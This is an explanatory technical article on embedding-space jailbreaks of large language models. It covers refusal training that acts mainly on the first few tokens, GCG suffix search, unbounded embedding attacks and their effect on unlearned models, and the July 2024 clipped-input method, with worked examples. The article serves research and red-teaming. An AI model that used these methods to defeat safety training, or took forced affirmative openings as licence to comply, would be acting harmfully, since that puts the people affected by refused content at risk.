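# Clipped Embedding Attacks on Large Language Models

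## What embeddings, norm balls and jailbreaks are

An embedding attack gets a large language model to produce text that its developer trained it to refuse. The model first converts each word or word piece of its input into a vector of numbers. The attacker adjusts those numbers directly until the model gives the refused answer, and the adjusted vectors need not correspond to any word. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and to the gradients an attacker can compute from them. In a clipped embedding attack, a variant from July 2024, the attacker also resets any number that is too far from its average over the model's vocabulary.

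The method combines research on adversarial examples and jailbreaks. Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that a person sees no change, but a classifier assigns the wrong label. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a chatbot produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. Most of the technical terms come from the work on images, and some have a different meaning when the input is language.

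### One prompt, from text to probabilities

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to give pancake recipes, and a user sends it the prompt "How do I make pancakes?" This prompt is a harmless stand-in for the requests that real models refuse.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from the model's fixed vocabulary. The result might be "How", "do", "I", "make", "pan", "cakes" and "?". The chat application then adds other tokens, including a marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker typing into the chat can therefore write anything inside the user's turn but cannot change the markers or the earlier conversation, and that the last tokens before the answer are always the application's.

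The model then looks up each token in a table, so seven tokens become seven vectors. The table has one row for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and that row is the token's embedding $E(v)$, a vector of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is typically in the thousands. The model's layers transform these vectors and output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability that token $x_{n+1}$ follows the $n$ tokens before it is written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The application picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it.

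After the lookup, the model does only arithmetic on real numbers, which works on any vectors of the right length, whether or not they appear in the table. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes attacks at the text stage from attacks at the embedding stage. A customer of a hosted model can usually send only text, but someone who has the weights can skip the lookup and feed in vectors that belong to no token. They can also type in the first words of the answer or retrain the model.

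### Refusal training and the first few words

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it further so that it answers requests helpfully and refuses dangerous ones. They usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with preference-based methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to produce answers that earn a higher reward, where the reward reflects human judgements. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

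Safety training can get most of its effect by making the first few words of a refusal likely, because a base model can already finish one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue.

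Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens. After that, the safety-trained model continued much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer.

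Part of the reason is the training data. Qi and colleagues observe that people do not naturally write examples in which an answer begins to comply and then refuses. And a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a compliant opening during reinforcement learning, so the reward never penalises what would have followed. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical explanation. Language models tend to extend an answer in the direction it has already taken, a property they call autoregressive consistency. In base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in a given answer rose sharply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the training gradient, so the tokens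 after "I cannot" contribute little and the updates fall mainly on the opening. The paper's theorem assumes probabilities close to 1. Lyu, Cai and colleagues consider measured values of around 0.5 already high for open-ended language, so they present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

The attacker can therefore use just the opening of the answer as the target output. If the attack makes the pancake model begin with "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:", the recipe will probably follow.

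A model does not always continue the way it began. In one of Carlini and colleagues' text experiments, the model Vicuna opened with an insult and then took it back, saying that it was joking and was programmed to be polite. There is also evidence that models' internal states still distinguish harmful content well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the model's internal state at that point. That state separated harmful content from harmless more cleanly the later the tokens were inserted, although the ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as acting almost exclusively on the first few output tokens. It cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper for this, so it is better evidence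 of what the field believes than of how the newest models behave.

### The loss and the signed gradient step

To search for an input that makes the target output likely, the attacker needs a number that falls as the target output becomes more probable. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the negative logarithm of its probability. With $x$ for the input and $y^\star$ for the target output of $H$ tokens,

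$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^\star_i \mid x, y^\star_{<i}).$$

If the pancake model gives "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and it falls to about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. The attacker can compute the loss in one pass through the model by inserting the target tokens and reading off the probability of each.

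Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, but an attack of this kind holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, has one entry for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all the entries together.

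Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry. They worked with image classifiers and wanted to raise the loss on the correct label, so they added the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss. Each pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down. An attacker who wants one particular output lowers the loss on that output instead, and therefore subtracts, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did when they pushed images towards a chosen wrong label. If three input numbers have gradient entries 0.02, −3.1 and 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the targeted step changes them by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The sizes of the entries drop out.

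Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect by considering a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum shifts by more than a thousand times the average magnitude of a weight. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and a single step with $\epsilon = 0.007$ did change the label that the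 classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. In that image encoding, 0.007 is the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record.

### Norm balls and projection

With no limit on the change, an attack on an image classifier proves little, since anyone can alter a classifier's output by replacing the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin by specifying a set of allowed perturbations. The usual choice is a norm ball: all points within a set distance of a centre, here the original input, under a stated measure of distance. The distance limit is the radius, $\epsilon$. For a perturbation $\delta$ the two common measures are

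$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ ball limits each coordinate separately and has the shape of a box. The $\ell_2$ ball limits ordinary straight-line distance and is round.

An attacker who takes many small steps will sooner or later step outside the ball. Projection replaces the point outside with the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which alternates the two operations. In its targeted form, with $s$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection,

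$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - s \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t))\right).$$

Projection onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball is clipping, which moves any coordinate outside its allowed interval to the nearest end of that interval and leaves the others unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues clipped every pixel this way after every step, and also kept each value between 0 and 255 so that the result remained a valid image. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length equals $\epsilon$, an operation called normalization in lecture slides from Tulane University. If the perturbation is $(3, 1)$ and the radius is 2, clipping gives $(2, 1)$, which changes the direction, while $\ell_2$ projection gives roughly $(1.90, 0.63)$, which keeps the direction by shrinking both coordinates.

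How large a perturbation a given radius allows depends on the norm and the number of coordinates. A corner of the $\ell_\infty$ box of radius $\epsilon$ lies at a straight-line distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$ from the centre, where $k$ is the number of coordinates, so the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls look alike in two dimensions but not in many. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 0.3, on images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A corner of that box is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.4 from the original image, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.3. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 4.5 does not reach the corner, but it allows 20 pixels to change from fully black to fully white. Mądry and colleagues remark that perturbations at this $\ell_2$ radius could confuse even a human.

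For images, the radius can be judged by how visible the change is to a person. Kurakin and colleagues tried radii from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest radii and essentially destroyed the picture at the largest. They limited their later experiments to radii of 16 or less, at which a viewer sees slight noise, if anything. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier could be expected to label that image correctly.

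Embeddings have no such visual test, because people don't look at them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts a small ball around the embedding of each token in the prompt, which is the closest parallel to the image case. But even a small perturbation generally leads to a point that no text can produce. Whether a radius counts as small for a language model therefore depends on how far apart the token embeddings are and how the model responds to points between them.

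### Jailbreaks made of text, as of 2023

A token-space jailbreak is an input made of real text that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, often disguising the request as a story or role-play. Early attempts to find jailbreaks automatically, using methods that had worked well on images, had little success.

Carlini and colleagues documented the contrast in June 2023. They ran two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, against chat models, altering up to 30 tokens to try to make the model emit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, the only one of their three text models with safety training, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on the older model GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. ARCA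 solved 11.1% of these and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to alter, ARCA still solved only 30.6%. The attacks were weak, so their failure against Vicuna was not evidence that it was safe.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. Projected gradient descent on the pixels produced the toxic target every time on all four systems they tried. They allowed an arbitrarily large radius and measured the distortion afterwards. The distortion was small, averaging between 0.86 and 3.91 in $\ell_2$ distance, though the starting images were random noise rather than photographs. The pictures affected the language model only through vectors, so the result already showed that some input vectors defeat safety training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured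 that a better search would find text that did the same.

Zou and colleagues published one the following month. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a suffix of real tokens to place after it. The target output is an opening that repeats the request, like the pancake opening above. They found the repetition useful because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" likely just by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

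A suffix is hard to optimize because it can only change by whole tokens. With a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, a suffix of only ten has about $10^{45}$ possible forms. The best token for one position depends on the tokens in all the others, so the attacker cannot choose each token independently. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if the token at any position were swapped for any other in the vocabulary. But the estimate is often wrong, because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large change in embedding space. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to list promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them to get the true loss, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

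GCG elicited harmful behaviour from Vicuna in 99 of 100 test cases and the exact target text in 88 of 100. AutoPrompt, an older method of similar design, produced the exact text in 25% of cases. GBDA and PEZ, which also search for real tokens but optimise continuous quantities in the process, never produced it. GCG's output is text, so an attacker can paste it into a model whose weights are secret. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models reached attack success rates (the share of test cases judged successful) of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Schwinn and colleagues note that perturbed embeddings do not transfer in this way because each model has its own embedding space.

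Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, nearly all of them to check candidate token swaps. An attacker who doesn't restrict the input to real tokens has no swaps to check and can follow the gradient directly.

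## 2023 to early 2024: embedding attacks without a bound

In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues described an attack that follows the gradient in embedding space and doesn't limit how far the vectors may move. They assumed an attacker who has downloaded an open model and wants to use it for something like producing misinformation in bulk. This attacker cares only about the model's output, so the vectors don't have to resemble ordinary embeddings.

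On Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack triggered the target output for every harmful instruction in a set that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. It took 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. This success rate covers only the target output. Schwinn and colleagues printed some of the answers that followed but did not score them.

The February preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) scored whole answers, tested more models and applied the attack to models trained to forget. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year uses different models, a different test set and a different way of judging answers, so some results exist in two versions.

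### How the attack works

In the pancake example, the attacker looks up the embeddings of "How do I make pancakes?" and places one or more free vectors after them, where further tokens would normally go. Let $e$ be the instruction's embeddings, $z^t$ the free vectors at step $t$, and $[e; z^t]$ the two in sequence. With the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and step size $s$ as before, the update is

$$z^{t+1} = z^t - s \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_z \mathcal{L}([e; z^t])\right).$$

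Every coordinate of every free vector moves by $s$ at each step, while the instruction's embeddings stay fixed. An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so even with a single free vector the attacker can adjust 4,096 numbers at once, whereas GCG changes one token per step.

This is projected gradient descent without the projection. A signed step does not shrink when the gradient does, so a coordinate can move as far as $ts$ from its starting value in $t$ steps, with no other limit on the distance. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, momentum and other optimisers, and found that signed steps were the most stable. In their 2023 experiments, the attack had also worked without the sign but needed about ten times as many iterations.

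In their 2023 attack, Schwinn and colleagues added the perturbation to the embeddings of the prompt itself, either to a reserved part or to all of it, and appended nothing. They printed the update with a plus sign, which would raise the loss, but their stated aim was to lower it, so the sign should be a minus.

The 2024 work distinguishes individual from universal attacks. In an individual attack, the attacker optimises separate free vectors for each instruction. In a universal attack, one set of free vectors has to work for $N$ instructions, so the attacker minimises the average loss

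$$\min_z \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i([e_i; z]),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the target output for instruction $i$. If the resulting vectors also work on new instructions, the attacker can reuse them without further optimisation. To find out, researchers optimise on part of the instruction set and test on the rest.

### Success on the first try and on any try

The February experiments used 520 instructions and four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama Guard, a model built to screen conversations. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "Sorry". They measured the success of individual attacks in two ways. The first affirmative response rate is the share of instructions for which the attack succeeds at the first iteration that triggers the target output. For the cumulative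 success rate, they collected 20 answers at regular intervals during the optimisation and counted the instruction as a success if at least one answer was successful.

| Model | First affirmative response, 1 vector | First affirmative response, 20 vectors | Cumulative, 1 vector | Cumulative, 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 53.8% | 68.5% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 94.6% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
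| Mistral-7B | 93.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.7% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

Schwinn and colleagues summarise the cumulative results as 100% on every model except Vicuna, which reached 99.4%. These figures use the number of vectors that worked best for each model. Llama-2, for example, reached 100% only with 20 vectors.

The difference between the two rates is largest on Llama-2, where they are 68.5% and 100% with 20 vectors. A model can produce the target output and still refuse in the next sentence, and the first affirmative response then counts as a failure. But the vectors keep changing, so every later answer is another chance to succeed. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, at least one of 20 would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^{20}$, which is about 99% even for $p = 0.2$. Attempts from the same run resemble one another, so the real gain is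 smaller.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that a safe model should not give a harmful answer on any of several attempts. This standard is reasonable when the attacker has a private copy of the model and can try as often as they like, keeping the best result. However, a cumulative rate over several attempts is not comparable with a rate from a single attempt.

The refusal phrases are a weaker part of the evaluation, because the check counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer that includes "Sorry" as a failure. On Mistral, universal attacks tested on the same instructions scored 97.7% with one, five or 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues list twelve instructions on which most attacks failed, and twelve out of 520 is 2.3%, which matches the shortfall. All twelve contain the letters "legal", mostly in "illegal drugs" but once in a request about avoiding taxes "legally", so the failures may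 come from the keyword check and not from the model.

For the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues instead used a judge model from the HarmBench benchmark. Individual attacks reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on every model, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two models trained with circuit breaking, a defence that had stopped nearly all attacks in its developers' own tests. The researchers ran ten times as many iterations against the two circuit-breaking models. The embedding attacks took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds of compute time each, compared with 213 to 2,216 seconds for text attacks.

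It is unclear how much of this success comes from the free vectors. According to the appendices of both versions, the models generated each answer as a continuation of the instruction, the free vectors and the target output. If Schwinn and colleagues inserted the target output themselves, some of the models might have complied because of this opening alone, as the models Qi and colleagues tested often did. Neither version reports a run with the target output but no free vectors.

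### The comparison with fine-tuning

Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safety training by training it further. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful conversations from an Anthropic dataset, and after 50 iterations the attack success rate was 88.8%. A universal embedding attack, optimised on 130 instructions and tested on the other 390, reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory than fine-tuning and needed only instructions and affirmative openings, not examples of harmful answers.

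The comparison is slightly uneven because fine-tuning stopped at 50 iterations and might have caught up by 90. The iterations also differ, since a fine-tuning step uses a small batch of examples and the universal loss averages over all 130 instructions. In the NeurIPS version, the attack matched fine-tuning after only 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20. The fine-tuning rate in that version is still 88.8%, although Schwinn and colleagues had changed both the instructions and the judge, and they do not comment on the rate staying the same. The results do support the more modest claim that free vectors can undo safety training about as well as a short fine-tuning run, with little compute and without changing the weights.

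### Knowledge or forced words

An attack that gets a model to give an answer may have removed an obstacle to information already in the model's weights, or it may have found vectors that make the model produce particular words whether or not the weights contain that information. Schwinn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with unlearned models, which developers have trained further to remove particular information. If the target output doesn't contain the answer and the model gives it anyway, the information has to come from the weights.

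Their main test used a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write 55 simple questions, along with affirmative target outputs that did not give the answers away, and checked the model's answers for keywords. The original Llama-2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The unlearned model answered 3.6% correctly without the attack and up to 30.9% with it.

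Only the attack figure counts repeated attempts, while the other two come from one answer per question, so the apparent near-complete recovery may be overstated. For the attack, a question counts as correct if the right answer appears at least once during the optimisation. The February preprint gives 100 attempts per question, while the NeurIPS version gives 20 in its main text and 100 in its appendix. The 30.9% also includes words read from the model's intermediate layers, which adds candidate answers at every iteration. With the final layer alone, the best result was 25.5%.

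Schwinn and colleagues also ran the unlearned model 100 times per question without any attack, drawing each token at random from the ten most probable. At the best of five sampling temperatures, the right answer appeared at least once for 27.8% of the questions. So repeated sampling alone achieves most of the recovery, and the attack's advantage of 3.1 percentage points amounts to fewer than two of the 55 questions. The attack did make individual answers more accurate. When it had triggered the affirmative opening, 9.7% of answers were correct, compared with 3.6% for random sampling. Combining both methods recovered the right answer for 38.2% of the questions, more than the original model's 34.5%, but the original model had only one try per question.

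The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama-2 on these facts and then applied two unlearning methods. The attack raised word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods to between 0.49 and 0.54. The target output was "Sure, the answer is" for every question, which can't supply the answers, so it is hard to explain the increase as the attack forcing the model to output particular words. But word overlap is a loose measure, and an answer with the right phrasing and the wrong fact still gets partial credit.

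In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many free vectors an attack needed to make a model produce a target output containing the answer. On TOFU, a Llama-2 model trained on the invented authors needed 2.95 on average, seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the unmodified Llama-2 needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. The unmodified model had never seen the authors, so the vectors must have supplied the facts about them.

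They then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One free vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400, although some runs needed several restarts. Chen and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning in which the task is to produce one particular text. Prompt tuning is an established technique that adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors without changing its weights.

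Chen and colleagues conclude that such attacks cannot show whether unlearning worked. This is true when the target contains the answer, but it doesn't directly apply to the Harry Potter and TOFU tests of 2024, where the target did not contain it. In those tests, a correct answer is evidence that the model still has the knowledge, unless repeated guessing could explain it. The same reasoning applies to harmful requests, where the attacker supplies only the opening and the model has to produce the content. But Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether that content was correct, and they acknowledge that forcing an affirmative opening might lead the model to make more things up.

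The NeurIPS version adds a small experiment on training data. Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on 527 sentence pairs from the first Harry Potter book, so that Llama-3-8B would continue one sentence with the next. On 100 other pairs, the word overlap between the model's output and the real continuation rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They take this as evidence that the attack extracts memorised text. But vectors optimised on the book's own sentences could also push the model towards its names and style, which would increase the overlap even if the model had not memorised the exact passage.

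### Why more optimisation made the answers worse

Schwinn and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the model sometimes became incoherent and repeated the same phrase. They ran the attacks behind their printed answers for 500 steps, although fewer than nine passes were usually enough to trigger the target output. In the 2024 tests on unseen instructions, vectors from the last iteration did worse than vectors from earlier ones in every setting. Schwinn and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the unbounded vectors fit the target output so closely that the rest of the answer gets worse.

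The update rule makes this likely. The loss depends only on the probability of the target output, so it does not penalize steps that make the later text incoherent. Once that probability is close to 1, the loss can barely decrease further, but every signed step still moves every coordinate by the full step size.

Adding free vectors can lower the success rate at the last iteration. With a universal attack on Vicuna, it fell from 87.1% with five vectors to 71.2% with 20. On Llama-2, it rose from 79.4% with one vector to 95.6% with 20 when Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on the instructions they had optimised it on. When they optimised on a quarter of the instructions and tested on the rest, it fell from 89.7% to 66.9%. The cumulative rate for universal attacks never fell below 97.7%, so the attacks succeeded on nearly every instruction at some point during the run, even if the final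 vectors failed.

The pattern was similar on the Harry Potter questions. Attacks with a single free vector did better than attacks with 20, and universal attacks did better than individual ones. Schwinn and colleagues interpret both results as regularisation, meaning that an attack has less room to overfit when it has fewer numbers to adjust or more instructions to satisfy at once.

For the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues also measured how far the attacks moved the vectors. On the Harry Potter questions, perturbations with a larger $\ell_2$ norm were associated with fewer correct answers and higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. This suggests that distance itself degrades the output, but the vectors also tend to move further the longer an attack runs, so the number of steps could explain the correlation instead.

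Perplexity can fail to detect repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and therefore has low perplexity. Attacked models produced text with lower perplexity than unattacked ones on the harmful instructions, but this does not show that quality held up. For the same reason, adding a perplexity term to the loss, which Schwinn and colleagues had suggested in 2023, might not stop the repetition. The keyword check of February 2024 also misses repetition, because it counts a repeated phrase with no refusal in it as a success.

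Schwinn and colleagues left the instruction's embeddings unchanged and appended the free vectors to them, because they expected that changing the instruction directly would cause overfitting and degrade the text. Appending vectors, using fewer of them and optimising over many instructions all reduce the attacker's freedom, but none of these methods limits how far a vector can move. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) introduced clipping to counter the repetition.

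## July 2024: how clipping confines the input

Schwinn and colleagues always began with a written instruction and either perturbed its embeddings or placed free vectors after it. In the clipping paper of July 2024, Xu and colleagues left out the instruction, so the input consisted only of free vectors. The attacker fixed only the target output in advance.

In the pancake example, the attacker chooses the target "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:" and looks for a sequence of vectors after which the model is likely to write it. The attacker never enters "How do I make pancakes?" or anything else that names the topic, so the target has to name it.

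When the input contains no instruction, the attacker can adjust every number in it. Xu and colleagues tested several input lengths, including 40 vectors of 4,096 coordinates each, which gives 163,840 adjustable numbers. Adjusting so many numbers risks overfitting, so they limited how far each number could lie from its coordinate's average over the vocabulary.

### The starting vectors

The method needs two statistics for each coordinate of the embedding table. For a vocabulary $V$ and a coordinate $h$, the mean and standard deviation over all tokens are

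$$\mu_h = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} E(v)_h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\left(E(v)_h - \mu_h\right)^2}.$$

The means together form the vocabulary mean $\mu$, a vector that has as many dimensions as an embedding but usually doesn't match any token's embedding.

Xu and colleagues tried three kinds of starting input:

- the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, which correspond to real but meaningless text
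- Gaussian vectors, which are random noise around the vocabulary mean
- a mixture, with half the vectors from random tokens and half from Gaussian noise

If the noise has the same spread as the vocabulary, random tokens and Gaussian vectors start at the same root-mean-square distance from the vocabulary mean, $R = \sqrt{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}$. This distance is a useful unit for measuring the allowed region.

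The Gaussian vectors still differ from real embeddings. Each has 4,096 independent coordinates of equal spread, so their distances from the mean vary by only about 1%. Token embeddings vary much more in length. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 0.69 in Qwen2-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Independent noise also doesn't reproduce any relationships between coordinates, such as two coordinates that tend to be large in the same tokens.

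### One iteration

At each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the target output at the current vectors $z^t$, takes a signed step of size $s$ and clips the result:

$$z^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(z^t - s\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(z^t))\right).$$

For a coordinate $h$ of any vector $x$ in the input, the clip is

$$\mathrm{clip}(x)_h = \min\left(\max(x_h,\; \mu_h - \alpha\sigma_h),\; \mu_h + \alpha\sigma_h\right),$$

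where $\alpha$ is the multiplier, the number of standard deviations that the attacker allows on either side of the mean.

The limits depend only on the embedding table, so the attacker computes them once and uses the same limits for every target and at every position in the input. Clipping takes almost no computation compared with a pass through the model.

Clipping restores the projection that Schwinn and colleagues had left out in 2023. The loss and the signed step stay the same, but a coordinate at the end of its interval can no longer move outwards. If the sign of its gradient changes, the next step moves it back inwards.

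### A box around the average token

The clip allows a vector $x$ if $|x_h - \mu_h| \le \alpha\sigma_h$ for every coordinate. One interval per coordinate makes a box, with sides of different lengths because the coordinates have different spreads. Measuring each coordinate in its own standard deviations turns the box into a cube. With

$$u_h = \frac{x_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}, \qquad \text{the condition becomes} \qquad \|u\|_\infty \le \alpha.$$

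The allowed region is therefore an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\alpha$ in the rescaled coordinates. Clipping also returns the allowed point closest to the unclipped point in straight-line distance, because it minimizes each coordinate's contribution to that distance.

Despite the rescaling, the signed step moves every coordinate by $s$ in the original units, which is $s/\sigma_h$ standard deviations. The less tokens differ in a coordinate, therefore, the fewer steps it takes to reach the end of its interval.

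The box is centred on the vocabulary mean, whatever input the attacker starts from. This is the main difference from the norm balls used on images, which are centred on the original picture. Xu and colleagues have no original prompt, so they have no natural point to measure changes from. The clip limits how far each coordinate of a vector can be from its average across the vocabulary. A vector that starts as the embedding of "pan" may end up anywhere in the box, including at the embedding of an unrelated token.

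The clip is more like the limit Kurakin and colleagues used to keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, because it keeps each number in a plausible range regardless of its starting value. But almost every point in the embedding box corresponds to no token, whereas any whole numbers from 0 to 255 make a valid image.

Clipping also leaves unusual combinations of ordinary values unchanged. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Both coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so even with $\alpha = 1$ the box contains $(1, -1)$, although no token has coordinates with opposite signs.

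Another way to keep vectors near the vocabulary mean $\mu$ is to add a penalty to the loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses $\lambda\|x - \mu\|_2^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty's pull toward the mean grows with distance, but a strong enough gradient can outweigh it at any point. Clipping has no effect on vectors inside the box, but it prevents any gradient from moving them outside. The penalty also treats all coordinates alike, whereas clipping allows a wider range in coordinates where tokens differ more.

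### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a vocabulary of four tokens with embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. The vocabulary mean is $(0, 0)$. The variances are

$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \frac{0 + 0 + 4 + 4}{4} = 2,$$

so the standard deviations are 0.71 and 1.41. With $\alpha = 2$, the first coordinate must lie within ±1.41 and the second within ±2.83. All four tokens are inside.

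Suppose a signed step has taken a vector to $(1.6, -3.0)$. Both coordinates are outside their intervals, so clipping moves the vector to $(1.41, -2.83)$, a corner of the box. In standard deviations, the vector moves from $(2.26, -2.12)$ to $(2, -2)$.

If the vector had started at the token $(1, 0)$, an attacker could instead confine it to an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 around that token. The displacement from the token is $(0.6, -3.0)$, which has length 3.06. Shrinking it to length 0.5 gives $(0.10, -0.49)$, so the projection returns $(1.10, -0.49)$.

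| | Centre | Limit | Result for $(1.6, -3.0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | Vocabulary mean $(0, 0)$ | 2 standard deviations per coordinate | $(1.41, -2.83)$ |
| $\ell_2$ ball | Token $(1, 0)$ | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | $(1.10, -0.49)$ |

The $\ell_2$ projection keeps the vector close to its starting token. After the clip, the vector is 2.86 from $(1, 0)$ and 1.64 from $(0, -2)$, so its nearest token has changed. It is 3.16 from the vocabulary mean, although no token is more than 2 from that mean.

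### How far the corners are

The distance from the centre of the box to a corner follows from the lengths of its sides. At a corner every coordinate is $\alpha\sigma_h$ from its mean, so the distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h (\alpha\sigma_h)^2} = \alpha\sqrt{\sum_h \sigma_h^2} = \alpha R.$$

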